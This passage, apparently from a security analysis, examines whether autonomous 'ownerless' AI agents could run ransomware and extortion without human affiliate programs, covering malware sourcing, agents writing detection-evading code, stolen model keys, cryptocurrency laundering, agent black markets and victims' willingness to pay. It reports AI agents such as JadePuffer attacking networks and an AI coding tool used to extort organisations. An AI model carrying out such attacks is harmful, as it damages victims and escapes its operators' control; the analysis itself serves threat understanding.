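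Malware is also becoming easier to replace. An agent expelled from a program could adapt the leaked code of LockBit 3.0 or Conti. JadePuffer simply used the database's own encryption function in its first attack.

Agents may also be able to do the work of crypter sellers. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who had about a dozen AI agents write malware and test it against three companies' security products. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and more than 70 ways to avoid detection. The attacker later used the results to deploy ransomware.

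Human affiliates already switch suppliers when a product fails. Red Piranha (2026), a security company, reports that 3AM ransomware first came to public attention in 2023, when an affiliate used it after security software had blocked LockBit. The replacement reached only three machines, and two of them blocked it as well. An agent's replacement could also be blocked, but the agent would not have to stop attacking because one affiliate program had refused it.

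An affiliate of The Gentlemen kept attack tools on a Russia-linked host that caters to criminals, according to VPN Central's *Exposed server leaks TheGentlemen ransomware toolkit, victim credentials, and ngrok tokens*. But JadePuffer kept its new ransomware on Google's cloud. Ordinary hosts are more likely to close an account used for attacks, so an agent that used them would have to move more often.

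ZeroFox describes a growing criminal trade in stolen keys that let buyers run language models at someone else's expense. An agent might not need to buy these keys, because it could search for them itself, as JadePuffer did on its victim's server.

### Getting paid without a program

Payment is harder to replace, because a victim has to believe that paying will help. ZeroFox argues that large programs such as Qilin and LockBit depend on this belief and will be cautious about AI that might damage it. Sicarii, another ransomware family, reportedly had a problem similar to JadePuffer's lost key, in which a bug introduced by AI made files unrecoverable even with a decryptor.

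An agent that could keep its keys safe might still struggle to convince victims that it would honour a deal. Suppose 11.5% of victims pay a well-known program, the rate in LockBit's leaked records, but only 5% would pay an unknown attacker. If each ransom is $100,000, an affiliate with an 80% share earns an average of $9,200 per victim. An agent working alone would keep all of each ransom but earn an average of only $5,000 per victim.

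Expulsion would therefore cut the agent's income per victim by nearly half. That could deter an agent that wanted to earn as much as possible. But if it could break into a network for a few hundred dollars, it could still make a good profit and keep attacking. If more than 9.2% of victims would pay an unknown attacker, the agent would earn more without the program and have no financial reason to obey its rules.

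Extortion with stolen data does not require a decryptor. In 2025 an attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to extort at least 17 organisations this way, according to ZeroFox. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. A person directed that campaign throughout, but an agent could make the same threat without any program's ransomware. It would still have to persuade victims that it would not publish the data after they paid.

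Cryptocurrency payments also leave a public trail. CloudSEK and TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, followed two confirmed Aur0ra payments and two probable ones. Most of the money went through two collection points. The people who controlled those points could cause an agent a lot of trouble by refusing to handle its coins. But one payment bypassed both points and reached a cash-out address through a long chain of small transfers, so the affiliates had more than one route.

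An ownerless agent might need much less laundering than a person, because it has no house or car to buy and costs little to run. If its suppliers accepted cryptocurrency, it would never have to turn the money into cash. It would still need suppliers who didn't check where the coins came from, or a way to hide their origin.

The agents in the retail campaign had a different problem, because stolen card details bring in no money until somebody uses or sells them. An agent could try to buy goods with the cards, but it would need a delivery address and usually a person to receive the goods. If it sold the details instead, it would depend on buyers in a criminal market, where a bad reputation could reduce its sales.

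### Markets for agents

A market built for AI agents could let them avoid dealing with human criminals. Its operators would have no reason to exclude a customer for being an AI or to ask for an owner. Molt Road, a website that presents itself as a black market for agents, is an example of the idea.

A listing on such a site is only a claim that something is for sale. Payments on a public ledger, or a later attack that used a password from a listing, would be better evidence of trade. People posed as agents on Moltbook, so even a completed sale would not prove that the buyer or seller was an AI. Nothing in the detailed accounts of JadePuffer or Aur0ra suggests a purchase on Molt Road.

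Agents would also have the same reasons as people to distrust each other, so they would need guarantors, deposits or some other protection to trade safely with strangers. A market that provided such protection would have its own reasons to exclude members, and its administrators would have some power over them.

Established criminal markets sold components for AI attacks in mid-2026. ZeroFox saw stolen access to models and chatbots without safety limits, priced from about $50 a month to $220 for lifetime use. By early August, it had not seen anyone sell an agent that could carry out a whole ransomware attack, and it believed this was because none was for sale, not because its monitoring had missed one.

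That absence may matter less than it seems, because the attacker in the retail campaign used open-source tools and did not need a criminal kit. ZeroFox also warns that skilled groups have little reason to advertise agents they built for themselves.

Posts mentioning AI across Telegram channels, forums and criminal markets rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026, according to research by the security company Halcyon that ZeroFox cites. Those posts came before JadePuffer, and the count doesn't measure how many members welcomed AI agents as partners or wanted to keep them out.

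### Replacing affiliates or working with them

Clark argues that running a ransomware operation now takes no more skill than running an agent. If so, program operators have a strong reason to replace their affiliates. An operator who gives affiliates 80% of each $100,000 ransom could use agents instead and keep that $80,000, minus the cost of running them. The operator would also avoid disputes over shares and the risk of losing skilled affiliates to a rival program.

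In early August 2026, ZeroFox predicted a less complete change. It said agents would very likely reshape affiliates' work within six to twelve months, but traditional attacks would continue alongside them. It thought human attackers still earned more from each successful break-in and could negotiate more reliably. It expected large programs to automate parts of their work, and agents mainly to help less skilled people enter the trade.

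New criminal methods can spread quickly once they work. Maze, a ransomware group, began combining encryption with threats to publish stolen data in late 2019, and at least 15 ransomware families had adopted the method by the end of 2020. ZeroFox thought JadePuffer was the start of a similar spread, though it had not yet seen another attacker copy it. Investigators have since described the retail campaign and the 3AM attack. Neither closely copied JadePuffer, since the retail campaign involved card theft and a person probably directed much of the 3AM attack. They still suggest that the use of agents is spreading beyond one attacker.

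The retail campaign also weakens ZeroFox's argument that agents are too unreliable to be very profitable, at least for crimes that do not involve negotiating with the victim. Ransomware is different because the attacker has to keep a promise after being paid. A language model may be able to write a convincing promise, but a ransomware program with a record of keeping its promises has an advantage.

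Business relationships could keep people important for longer than technical skill does. Hughes and colleagues trace much of the cybercrime economy to customer support, and the Aur0ra affiliate still did a good deal of bargaining. CloudSEK found a different split in each payment it examined, including 35/65 and 21/79, and learned from contacts that the parties negotiate the affiliate's share for each victim.

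However, an AI agent could bargain too. People have a clearer advantage when a launderer has to trust a partner with a large sum, because the launderer can threaten a person who steals it. That advantage may be small when the parties rely only on a deposit and good reviews.

The two forecasts have different consequences for exclusion. If people remain central, an agent that loses their trust will lose payments, launderers and buyers that it can't easily replace. If operators switch to their own agents, they may stop recruiting strangers, and an ownerless agent will be shut out without anyone having to identify it. But technology good enough to replace affiliates might also let that agent attack without an affiliate program. Excluding it from the operators' business would then not stop the attacks that provoke crackdowns on them.
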